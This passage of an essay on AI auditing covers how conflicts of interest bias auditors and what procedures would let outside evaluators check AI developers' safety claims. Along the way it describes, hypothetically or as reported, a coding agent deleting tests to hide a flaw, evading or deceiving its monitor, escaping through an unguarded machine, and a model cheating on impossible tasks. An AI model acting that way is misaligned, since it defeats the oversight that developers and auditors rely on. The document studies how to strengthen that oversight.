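In the same experiment, half the auditors read that the company in the case had hired them as its auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outsider who might invest in it. Across the five cases, those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the potential investor.

Both groups judged the accounting against the same rules, so their employer should not have mattered. The difference is modest, a little under 0.4 standard deviations, and a gap that size would arise by chance about 4% of the time. But Moore and colleagues had given the auditors very little reason to be biased. The client was imaginary, and nobody had to justify an answer to it. The auditors also had reason to be careful. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had recently come from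 Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. Their years of experience made no difference, unlike in the Sydney study.

To find out what causes such bias, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people in Pittsburgh, mostly in their twenties, for a negotiation over a fictional company. Each group of four had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side, and all four read the same information. After advising their side, the agents privately told the experimenters what they really thought the company was worth. They earned a bonus if they came within $3 million of the $14 million figure that a panel of professors had settled on.

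The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. They were unable to set their side's interests aside, even though they could have earned more by doing so. When the researchers asked how much their role had affected their valuations, the two sides' average answers accounted for only about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap.

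Some agents received a fixed $9, some earned more if their side got a better price, and some hoped that their side would reward them with future business. How the agents were paid had no significant effect on their private valuations, and those on a fixed fee were biased too.

Evaluators such as METR refuse payment from developers, but this result suggests that refusing money does not remove the bias that comes from working on someone's behalf. However, the experiment had only about 19 agents under each form of payment, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. The agents also had to take sides openly, which an AI evaluator never does. An embedded assessor who spends months among a developer's staff, trying to be useful to them, is perhaps partway between an agent and a stranger.

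In another experiment, all agents received a fixed fee. Some spent a few minutes getting to know the person they advised, some only exchanged paperwork, and some never met the person. The amount of contact had no significant effect. Agents who never met the person leaned toward that person's side by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the others, but this gap may be due to chance. A few minutes of conversation is also a poor substitute for years of friendship, so the experiment provides little evidence about social ties between evaluators and developers.

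Agents in that experiment were also overconfident. When they could bet on being within $1.5 million of the experts, 57% of them took the bet, but only 25% were that close.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this process "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. They argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If they are right, even honest auditors cannot reliably certify their own independence in fact. METR's frank account of how its relationships with companies affected its pilot is valuable, but it can cover only the concessions METR noticed.

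### How context changes what experts see

A client's account might also change how an expert reads the evidence. Some of the best-known experiments on this tested fingerprint examiners, who compare prints from crime scenes with prints from suspects. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to an American, Brandon Mayfield, and an independent examiner appointed by the court confirmed the match.

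Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006) used that mistake to mislead five experts, who had an average of 17 years' experience and had agreed to be tested at an unspecified time in the following year. A colleague showed each expert a pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had got wrong. It was actually a pair that the same expert had declared a match about five years earlier. The experts were told to ignore the background information and look only at the prints. Only one still called the pair a match. Three said it definitely was not, and the other said there was too little information to decide.

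This result is striking, but it comes from only five people, who were given a very strong hint. The study also didn't test experts who saw their old cases again without a hint. Dror and Charlton added that comparison in a follow-up, where they gave six experts eight pairs each from their own past work. Half of the pairs came with misleading but ordinary information, such as a claim that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime.

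| | Pairs | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hint that the prints did not match | 12 | 4 |
| Hint that the prints matched | 12 | 0 |
| No hint | 24 | 2 |

The experts changed four of 24 decisions when given a misleading hint and two of 24 when given none. If hints had no effect, a gap at least this large in the expected direction would appear about a third of the time. One expert made three of the six changes. The follow-up is therefore weak evidence that everyday hints mislead experts. It is fairly good evidence that experts sometimes contradict themselves even without a hint.

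Five of the six changes involved pairs that were hard to judge. In an earlier experiment, disturbing crime stories and photographs led 27 students to call more of the ambiguous pairs a match (58%, up from 47%), but hardly affected their answers on clear pairs. Training seems to offer some protection. In a later experiment, context affected novices more than experts, and it made the experts more reluctant to declare a match.

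Much of the evidence in an AI audit is ambiguous. Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example deletes a test and writes "this check is no longer needed". An evaluator might read this as an attempt to hide a flaw or as ordinary tidying. If the developer has already said that the agent has a harmless habit of removing old tests, the evaluator will probably read it as tidying. It should be much harder to explain away a clear case, such as the agent writing that it wants to deceive its monitor.

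An evaluator who never hears the developer's explanation could report a harmless habit of the system as sabotage, because that explanation may be both relevant and correct. A fingerprint examiner can safely work without hearing a suspect's confession, since it contains no information about the ridges on a finger.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the studies so far, participants mostly made judgments on paper. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the working conditions of real auditors for two years and then measured how pollution changed (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

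From 1996, the most polluting factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, had to submit yearly audits of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the results were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

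The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which made four changes:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a plant could not choose another.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
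- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- **Rewards for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made back-checks at some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups. Their estimates follow.

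| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. In the old reports, 73% of auditors' readings for particles of soot and dust fell just below the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without attracting attention. The new system made this less common, but 39% of auditors' readings still fell in that range, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

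Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new system, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system contribute to this difference, and limiting their influence lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

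Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when rewards for accuracy began. This suggests that the rewards may have helped, but the researchers did not randomize when they began.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of framing, because the regulator had fixed the pollutants and the form of the report for both groups. The new system changed whether auditors took the readings and reported them honestly. If an audit had missed a waste pipe, the back-check would have missed it too, because the colleges returned to the same places. Similarly, an AI evaluator who repeats a colleague's test of a monitored coding agent will confirm the result but learn nothing about an unmonitored copy. Plants in both groups also knew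 when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day.

The results apply most directly to commercial evaluators whose clients choose and pay them. They apply less directly to METR, which takes no fees, although it also depends on developers that can choose not to invite it back. In Gujarat, a plant under the new system could not dismiss its auditor. That may have mattered a great deal, but the new system also included three other changes.

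Two features of the setting also made success easier than it would be with AI. First, a second team can measure the same chimney and get roughly the same number, whereas two careful evaluators may disagree about whether a model meant to deceive. Second, the regulator could penalize plants. It had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment, so more truthful audits gave plants a reason to clean up. A truthful report on an AI developer may have much less effect if nobody can penalize the company for what the report reveals.

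### Fees and reputation

Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, argue that company accounts are not full of serious errors. They would be if clients' money corrupted auditors as easily as the Gujarat results suggest. American inspectors recently found deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined, a rate that US senators called "atrocious". But Doxey and colleagues found that auditors' opinions were highly accurate and that serious misstatements seemed to be getting rarer. They estimated the market value lost when companies disclosed serious errors at about 0.025% of the market's average value in a year.

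This is good evidence that investors can usually trust audited accounts, but weaker evidence that auditors resist their clients. Most companies' accounts are probably sound, so an auditor who approved everything unread would also be right most of the time. The figures also include only the errors that somebody eventually found. Similarly, if most AI models pose little risk, an evaluator who always agrees that the risk is low will have an excellent record until a dangerous model comes along.

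The main theoretical reason to expect honesty from auditors is reputation. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out DeAngelo's version of the argument. Auditors become cheaper to employ over time as they learn how a client works. They compete for new clients by charging less than cost in the first year, and earn the money back later. An auditor loses those later profits if the client leaves, so the client has some power over it. But an auditor caught going easy on one client may lose all the others, and their combined value acts as a "collateral bond" for good behavior.

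Suppose an auditor has *N* equally profitable clients, one of which will leave unless the auditor hides a problem. An honest auditor keeps *N* − 1 clients. A dishonest one keeps all *N* if nobody finds out and loses them all if somebody does. If the chance of discovery is *p*, dishonesty pays when

(1 − *p*)*N* > *N* − 1

which simplifies to *p* < 1/*N*. With 100 clients, dishonesty pays only if the chance of discovery is below 1%. With five clients, it pays at anything below 20%. This is why DeAngelo expected larger auditing firms to be more independent.

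Simunic and Stein were not convinced by the theory because nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much as they get to know a client, and because they found the link between the size of the bond and the chance of discovering a problem very vague. They considered the early tests of whether large firms do better audits suggestive but inconclusive. Some later research has found that larger auditors are more accurate, which fits the theory, but the reason may also be that large firms have better staff or more to lose in court.

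Higher fees do not reliably buy better audits. In *Do Clients Get What They Pay For*, Moon (2018) separated the premium that an auditor charges all its clients from the extra that it charges a particular one. Auditors with higher general premiums did better work, as the reputation argument predicts, but Moon found no evidence that quality was higher where a particular client paid unusually much. Moon tested only whether extra money improves an audit, so the study doesn't settle whether depending on a client for large fees makes an auditor lenient.

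Reputation also disciplines auditors only if their failures come to light and people blame them. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had charged the auditor in 93 of 533 cases of misrepresentation in company accounts, or 17%. It was significantly less likely to charge the largest firms. Kedia and colleagues note that auditors are unlikely to be at fault in every case, and that the largest firms may do better audits. Still, an auditor who signs false accounts has a fair chance of escaping charges.

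AI evaluators have fewer potential clients than large accounting firms because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. By the arithmetic above, a commercial evaluator with five such clients has a rather small bond. METR has no fees to lose, but it could lose access. Its donors presumably want honest reports, though, and it would lose much of its influence if people saw it as lenient.

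Such an evaluator probably has a strong reason not to hide a serious finding, because an employee or a later incident could reveal it and damage the evaluator's reputation. The evaluator has less reputational reason to resist a narrow scope, because outsiders can seldom tell what a broader evaluation might have found.

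## Letting developers correct facts without setting the scope

Several procedures let an auditor use the developer's knowledge and still choose what to examine, though all of them take time and can fail. The simplest is for the auditor to record, before the developer tells it anything, what it would examine, so that a narrow scope is visible later. Forensic laboratories and public audit offices already use versions of some of these procedures.

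### Writing the threat model first

The auditor starts with a bare outline of the system, such as "a coding agent that can edit research code", and spends perhaps two days listing who or what could cause harm with it and how. It dates the list and leaves a copy with someone outside both organizations before reading the developer's threat model. It then merges the two lists, gives a written reason for dropping any of its own items, and publishes both lists.

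This procedure addresses omissions that a reader of the developer's list would probably miss. An auditor who had written "a copy of the agent runs somewhere without its monitor" would ask about copies even if the developer's threat model mentioned only the official copy. But the auditor will waste some time on dangers the developer could have ruled out in a sentence.

The procedure is most likely to fail when the auditor merges the lists. An auditor comparing its two-page list with the developer's polished forty-page analysis may decide its own list was naive, so it should have to explain each item it deletes. Auditors who know a developer well also can't write a fully independent list. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times, so its initial list for the next one will probably resemble Anthropic's. Including someone who has never worked with the developer would help a little.

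A list made on the first day will also miss issues that only become apparent during the audit, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as they find them.

### Releasing information in stages

Forensic scientists apply the same idea to evidence. *Biased and Biasing* describes linear sequential unmasking, in which an examiner studies the crime-scene evidence before seeing anything from the suspect. Otherwise the examiner may reason in a circle, finding features in a smudged fingerprint because they already saw them in the suspect's. The FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on this approach partly because an official inquiry had found circular reasoning in the Mayfield case.

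*Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version. Experts receive only information relevant to their task, starting with the actual evidence. They receive the rest in an order based on how biasing, objective and relevant it is. A handwriting expert, for example, forms an opinion about the letters in a disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting.

An AI audit could have four stages, with the auditor writing down its findings after each:

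1. The developer provides the system, instructions for running it, and raw transcripts.
2. It provides technical records, such as lists of versions and monitor settings.
3. It explains particular behaviors that the auditor has asked about.
4. It shares its own conclusions about the risk.

Suppose the coding agent deletes a test, and the auditor notes at the first stage that the agent may have been hiding a flaw. At the third stage, the developer explains that the agent has a harmless habit of removing old tests. The auditor can accept this, but the earlier note gives the auditor a reason to check whether the deleted test was old.

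The evidence that order protects experts is mixed. Order made no difference in the experiment by Moore and colleagues. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants determined the manner of death in cases with a single gunshot wound. They tended to rely on the context more than on the autopsy, whichever they saw first, and those who started with the autopsy changed their conclusions to fit the context. The study attributes this to the autopsy contributing relatively little in such cases. Order should also matter little when the autopsy is clear. By this reasoning, staged release would help most with evidence that is informative but open to interpretation, as is much of what AI auditors read.

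The participants may also have been right to change their minds, since context can be good evidence, and so can a developer's explanation. Staged release is therefore probably more useful for recording which findings changed after the developer explained them than for any protection it gives the auditor's judgment.

The main drawback of staging is delay, which is serious in a six-week engagement. Withholding too much would also make the tests worse, because a developer often knows best how to run its model. Operating instructions therefore belong in the first stage and interpretations in the third. Staging doesn't help with material that the developer never releases.

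### Grading each claim

Readers of a system description usually can't tell which sentences the auditor checked. The auditor can tell them by marking each statement with one of three grades:

- **Asserted:** the developer said so.
- **Documented:** the auditor saw a record that supports it.
- **Tested:** the auditor tried it or measured it.

A documented claim should rest on a record made in the ordinary course of work, since a memo written for the auditor is only another assertion. Tested claims need a note of how much the test covered. The developer's own tests need one too, as METR's review of the Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report shows. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them, and that staff had done a basic review of those by hand. "Anthropic scanned 96% of its environments and briefly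 reviewed the rest" is much more informative than "Anthropic scanned its environments", even if both are only assertions to an outsider.

METR already does something similar. For most of the main claims in that report, it separately rated the reasoning, the information provided and how much it agreed with the claim. It agreed that the overall risk was very low but found significant issues with the reasoning, which a single grade would have hidden.

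These ratings don't show whether METR saw a record or took Anthropic's word. For example, METR suggested that Anthropic analyze whether the model wrote about its decisions to cheat in one set of impossible tasks. Anthropic replied that the model generally did, and METR withdrew the issue and marked it as resolved by private correspondence. With the three grades, readers would know whether METR had seen the transcripts.

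Grading takes little work, though it makes a long description tedious to read. Its weakness is that it applies only to what the description includes. If a description left out the research team, an auditor could grade every line without correcting the omission.

### Asking staff before they see the official answers

Interviews can reveal things that some employees know but whoever wrote the official answers does not. The auditor picks people at random from a staff list and talks to them before the developer circulates its answers. It asks open questions, such as "which copies of the agent have you used, and was the monitor on?" It then raises any discrepancies with the developer without naming anyone. METR's one interview in 2025 was a small step toward this.

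The auditor should keep people's first survey answers. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 cited a survey in which none of 16 employees believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five had originally said otherwise. Three had thought it likely, and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them, but was very uncertain how much. They may have misunderstood the question, in which case the follow-up made the survey more accurate. An auditor running the survey could have published both results, five out of 16 and none, with the reasons people gave for changing their answers.

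Audited organizations often prefer to give a single, agreed account. *Parliamentary scrutiny of public spending* (2015), published by HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, advises departments to send all communications with the state auditor through a single team. It also says it is essential that, before parliamentary hearings, all witnesses are "singing from the same hymn sheet". There are good reasons for this, such as avoiding confusion, but an auditor learns little more from ten people who have agreed on an answer than from one.

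Interviews take up employees' time and can expose them to retaliation, because in a small team it may be obvious who talked. They also fail when nobody knows about the problem, or when the auditor cannot publish what it hears, as can happen under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI.

### Sampling production records

Sampling raw records is the best defense against honest error because the records can reveal problems that nobody at the company knows about. The developer lists every place where the agent ran, and the auditor chooses the sample, reads the records and compares them with the description.

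How the auditor divides up the sample can matter more than its size. Suppose the research team with the switched-off monitor accounts for 0.5% of all sessions. A random sample of 200 sessions has about a 63% chance of including at least one of the team's (1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63), and the auditor would need about 600 sessions for a 95% chance. But if the company has 20 teams and the auditor takes ten sessions from each, a sample of 200 is certain to include the research team.

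This works only if the team is on the list. Anthropic's unprotected contractor conversations never reached its review systems, so a sample from those systems would have missed them. An auditor can compare the list with a total from an unrelated source, such as the bill for computing power. If the listed teams account for only 94% of the agents' computing, the developer should explain the other 6%. The auditor should also sample sessions that the developer's monitor hasn't covered. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, monitoring covered 10% of Claude Code use (Claude Code is Anthropic's coding tool), and METR recommended raising this to nearly 100%.

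Sampling the records is difficult because they contain trade secrets and private conversations, and because someone has to read them. A developer might reasonably insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises.

### Letting assurances lapse

A description can also go out of date. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured how quickly this can happen. Facchini had language models from five providers decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in characteristics such as gender, origin and university, and repeated the test over 13 months. The first round, in September 2025, included four models. A year later, the providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the access route that Facchini used. The fourth still had the same name, but its pattern of bias was significantly different, and it favored graduates of elite universities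 about a fifth less than before.

Providers' notice periods for such changes ranged from zero to six months. In both cases Facchini could check, they had not given the notice they stated. New York City, by contrast, lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

To deal with this, the auditor attaches conditions to each assurance, such as the model version and the monitor's settings, and sets a final expiry date. The developer must report any change to these conditions. Statements that depend on a changed condition lapse until someone rechecks them, while the others stand. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) similarly recommends that material changes trigger a reassessment proportionate to their significance and risk.

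An expired assurance is still partly useful. In every round, every model Facchini tested, including those that had replaced retired models, gave more money to founders from elite universities. The old audits were therefore a good guide to the kind of bias, though not to its size.

The auditor should write the conditions under which the assessment holds, because a developer can leave one out. Anthropic's sabotage reports list "load-bearing claims" that have to stay true for the assessment to apply to later models. The 2025 report included one about whether other major AI developers used Claude on a large scale, possibly with weaker safeguards. The report on Opus 4.6 omitted it, and METR considered this a significant issue because the argument about sabotage at other developers depended on that claim.

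If every small update canceled an assurance, few assurances would last a week and readers would stop paying attention. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining occasional thorough assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance, with reviews after major releases or serious incidents and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily. The developer would still usually have to notice a change and admit that it matters.

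### How public auditors handle drafts

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress and has decades of experience taking corrections from the agencies it criticizes. Its protocols (GAO, 2019) separate facts from conclusions. After collecting evidence, GAO meets with the agency to confirm that the critical facts are current, correct and complete. At this meeting, it may provide a written statement of facts and may discuss possible conclusions, but it does not provide the conclusions in writing.

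The agency later receives the whole draft and generally has 7 to 30 days to comment. It has to give a single position and explain any disagreement. If it offers new explanations that would materially affect the report, it must include any available supporting documents. GAO then decides what to change. It states in the report whether the agency agreed, answers any objections, and typically prints the agency's written comments in an appendix. If the comments don't arrive in time, GAO can publish without them and say why. It notifies the agency of significant changes in scope, but its protocols do not require the agency's consent.

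U.S. law requires the Government Accountability Office to state in its final report any significant change it made to a finding, conclusion or recommendation because of an agency's comments on an earlier draft, and to give the reasons. AI auditors could easily adopt the same rule.

GAO's process has two gaps. GAO does not reproduce agencies' technical comments, so readers can't see whether small corrections added up to a significant change. Agencies also decide which parts of a draft are classified or sensitive, much as AI developers decide what is confidential.

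The UK's National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, handles drafts more privately. It typically shows a department two drafts, one for the finance director and one for the accounting officer, the senior official who answers to Parliament for the department's spending. The head of the audit office has the final say over the report. If the two sides can't agree on the facts, HM Treasury tells the accounting officer to make sure the report states the disagreement and the reasons for it.

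Some critics say this process, which the British call clearance, softens reports. The Treasury's guidance partly supports this criticism. It tells departments to seek agreement on "completeness and balance" as well as accuracy, and to object to opinions and impractical recommendations that follow from disputed facts. It describes departments negotiating changes, and says that failures to agree are very rare because Parliament, the government and the press all dislike them. An auditor under this pressure could keep every fact but drop a harsh adjective or move a bad result to a later paragraph. "Balance" also involves framing, because it concerns which facts deserve attention.

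Outsiders can't tell how much softening occurs because the drafts stay secret. The National Audit Office (2024) refused a request for drafts of a report on compensation schemes, arguing that the drafts were unfinished and possibly wrong, and that releasing them would make departments less willing to share information. It also argued that clearance keeps public attention on the issues instead of on disputes over the facts. This is a real benefit, because an official who has already agreed to the facts can't spend a parliamentary hearing contesting them.

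According to the National Audit Office's *Transparency Report 2025-26* (2026), outside experts from Grant Thornton, RAND Europe and Risk Solutions reviewed 20 of its reports in 2025, rating qualities such as relevance, accuracy and accessibility. The ratings concern the finished text, so a report could do well on all three even if it had lost its most important criticism in clearance.

### Publishing both versions of a review

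METR publishes more of this history than the British auditors do. It received Anthropic's Opus 4.6 sabotage report on February 11, 2026, and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised its report, and METR (2026) published reviews of both versions.

An appendix to the second review lists every issue METR removed: two significant, six minor, and one that private correspondence had already resolved. One significant issue was that Anthropic's central argument assumed that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, though other stages of training could plausibly produce them too. The other was that Anthropic had not stated clearly enough, or in a testable form, what abilities a model would need for sabotage. Without the first review or this appendix, readers would not know that the original report had these weaknesses or that outside criticism had helped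 to fix them.

The appendix also discloses that METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training between two models. Anthropic could veto the whole review, a power METR wants to eliminate from future arrangements.

| | GAO | National Audit Office | METR on Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Final say on content** | GAO | The head of the office | METR, though Anthropic could redact or veto publication |
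| **What readers see of the developer's or agency's influence** | Written comments, GAO's replies, and significant changes with reasons | A note if the facts remain in dispute | Both reviews, the removed issues and the rewording |
| **What stays hidden** | Technical comments and classified material | Both drafts | Private correspondence and redacted material |

The National Audit Office's worry about candor also applies to METR's practice. A developer that expects criticism of its first draft to become public may send a later, more polished one, which would give the reviewer less chance to improve it. METR is more exposed to this risk than the British auditors, who have a legal right to information that METR lacks. But METR did the same again in May when it reviewed Anthropic's section on automated research, so the first experience evidently did not end the cooperation.

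The second reviews also have a weakness, because METR wrote them before Anthropic had published its revised text. METR promised a further update if the public version differed in ways that affected its opinions.

### Five claims about a coding agent

The following invented example combines several of these procedures. An auditor who examined the coding agent from March to June sends the developer five statements from the draft description. The developer asks to change each one.

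| Auditor's draft | Developer's request | Auditor's decision | Published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent ran on version 4.1 throughout the period. | Version 4.2 replaced it on June 9; see the deployment log. | Accept. The log confirms it. | The agent ran on version 4.1 until June 9 and on 4.2 afterwards (documented). Our tests cover only 4.1. |
| 2. The agent could not reach the internet from any of 60 machines that we chose at random from 300. | Say "the agent cannot reach the internet". | Reject. This goes beyond the test. | The agent could not reach the internet from any of 60 machines that we chose at random from 300 (tested). The developer says the other 240 have the same settings (asserted). |
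| 3. A second model monitors every session except those of the Larch team, which has switched it off. | Delete the exception, because Larch's copy is an experiment and not part of the system. The team's name is also confidential. | Keep the exception and remove the name. | A second model monitors every session except those of one research team, which has switched it off (documented). The developer considers this team's copy an experiment outside the system. We include it because it can edit the same research code. We removed the team's name at the developer's request. |
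| 4. The monitor caught 46 of 50 flaws that we planted. | Say "46 of 48". Two of the missed flaws were in code that never runs. | Accept for one flaw. The other is in code that runs weekly. | The monitor caught 46 of 49 planted flaws (tested). We excluded one flaw because it was in code that never runs. |
| 5. Training did not reward or penalize the agent's written reasoning. | Add "intentionally". | Accept, and disclose the change. | The developer says that it did not intentionally reward or penalize the agent's written reasoning (asserted). It asked us to add "intentionally". We have not examined the training records. |

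The first request corrects an error that probably only the developer would have caught. It also makes the report less reassuring, because the auditor's tests no longer apply to the version in use. If the assurances had been conditional on the model version, those based on the tests would have lapsed on June 9.

The second request matters, though it looks like a small improvement in style. If 15 of the 300 machines had an open connection, a random sample of 60 would miss all of them only about 3% of the time, so the auditor has good evidence against a widespread problem. But if only one machine had an open connection, the sample would miss it 80% of the time, and one may be enough for an agent to get out.

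The third request would remove a risk from the audit's scope. No one could settle from records whether an experiment counts as part of the system, so the auditor publishes the developer's reason and keeps the finding. If the developer had instead shown that the team's copy could edit only a disposable test codebase, it would have been disputing a fact, and the auditor might reasonably have reduced the finding to a footnote.

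The fifth request is the easiest to mishandle because the new word makes the sentence more accurate but also narrows its scope. The auditor publishes the word itself because a list of changes that recorded only "accepted" would hide that the scope had narrowed.

A developer that lost the argument over the third statement could still try to redact it as confidential. The auditor should then at least be able to publish that the developer redacted an exception to the monitoring, and that the redaction affects the audit's conclusion.

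## Rules on who appoints, pays and gives access to auditors

An auditor can use most of these procedures only if the developer, a standard or the law allows it. An auditor can write its own threat model without permission, but it can't sample a developer's records without access to them, and it will find it harder to publish an unwelcome finding if the developer chooses next year's auditor. Rules on appointment, payment and access could protect auditors from this pressure. As of December 2026, most rules that apply to AI developers leave these choices largely to the developer.

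### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state how much confidence readers can place in it, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor relies less on the company's word. The cost estimates below are very uncertain.

| Level | Usual form | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months on one system | Most of what the company states about itself, including how it trained the system | $300,000 to $600,000 |
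| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months of work on one or more systems and the company's practices | That the areas it samples are typical, and that nobody is actively deceiving it | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years, with every company activity presumed to be in scope | That the monitoring tools work, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous checks designed to catch deliberate cheating | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

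At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on formal statements by the company's staff. At AAL-2, the auditor uses the company's documents as a guide but bases its conclusions mainly on direct evidence, much as the FTC's 2019 order requires of Facebook's assessor. For example, an AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one in use. An AAL-3 auditor can examine any system, process or decision, and reviews major training runs and releases as they happen. At AAL-4, several separately chosen teams inspect buildings at short notice and test the hardware for tampering.

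In the coding agent example, an AAL-1 auditor would probably accept a description that left out the research team's unmonitored copy. An AAL-2 auditor would find the copy only if its samples or interviews happened to include that team. An AAL-3 auditor should find the copy, because it can look anywhere and compare the description with records of computing use.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 if significant investment began soon. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic that autumn came fairly close to AAL-2 in depth of access but covered a much narrower subject. An auditor working at either recommended level can therefore easily miss an undisclosed system.

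The rules on independence also get stricter at each level, and starting at AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. This is practical, since a company can buy an AAL-1 audit today without waiting for a new institution to be set up. But it gives the least protection to the auditors who rely most on what the company tells them.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to infer that the withheld information is unfavorable. They cite accounting standards, which are somewhat milder: an accountant who cannot get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one. An AI auditor could do the same, for example by reporting that it could not rule out unmonitored copies of the coding agent because the developer wouldn't disclose which teams run it. The refusal would then count against the developer publicly,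 although the developer may still prefer that to having the auditor's findings disclosed.

### The evaluators' own standard

In December 2025, eight organizations, including METR, Transluce, RAND and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. It covers access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information.

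The AEF-1 standard favors letting the evaluator frame the evaluation. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators should be free to choose their measures, decide how to bring out a model's abilities, and define success and failure. The standard allows a developer to pay for an evaluation as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

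SecureBio has published how it applies the standard, which it helped to write. It asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the developer will release, and another without safety filters or safety training. It discloses which versions it received and says in its public report if it considers its access insufficient. It charges some companies for the cost of the work. Developers see its reports in advance so that they can identify confidential business information, but they cannot use redaction to hide poor results. SecureBio also states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

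These terms are better than those OpenAI described in 2025, under which OpenAI approved publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. SecureBio also publishes its own report alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It keeps some test questions entirely private, and gives developers only summary scores on its other private tests so that they can't train a model to answer particular questions.

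However, AEF-1 commits only the evaluators that adopt it, so a developer that dislikes its terms can look for one that hasn't. An evaluator that doesn't get enough access can disclose this or decline the work, but can't make the developer provide more. Even disclosure would improve on past practice. *Audit Cards* (2025), a review of published evaluations, found that most left out crucial context such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and level of access.

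### The developers' case for using their own framework

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) divides outside assessments by three purposes. For confirmation, assessors check the developer's work within the developer's own framework. For robustness, they test the same safety claims with their own methods. For supplementation, they provide the developer with expertise or extra staff.

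In favor of confirmation, the Forum argues that reviewers who work within the developer's framework can find where its methods consistently overstate or understate a risk. For example, they might notice that a test meant to measure the ability to build a biological weapon really measures general microbiology knowledge. The developer can fix that test immediately, whereas an outsider's unrelated test might only produce a second score that is hard to compare with the first. METR's review of gpt-oss supports this argument, since OpenAI corrected a flawed biology test and reran its models within weeks.

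The Forum also acknowledges that reviewing test methods cannot catch errors that appear only when somebody runs the test, and that documents describe what a developer intended, which may differ from what it built. Independent methods can reveal risks "invisible to internal evaluation frameworks". The Forum therefore agrees with the critics that outsiders sometimes need their own framing.

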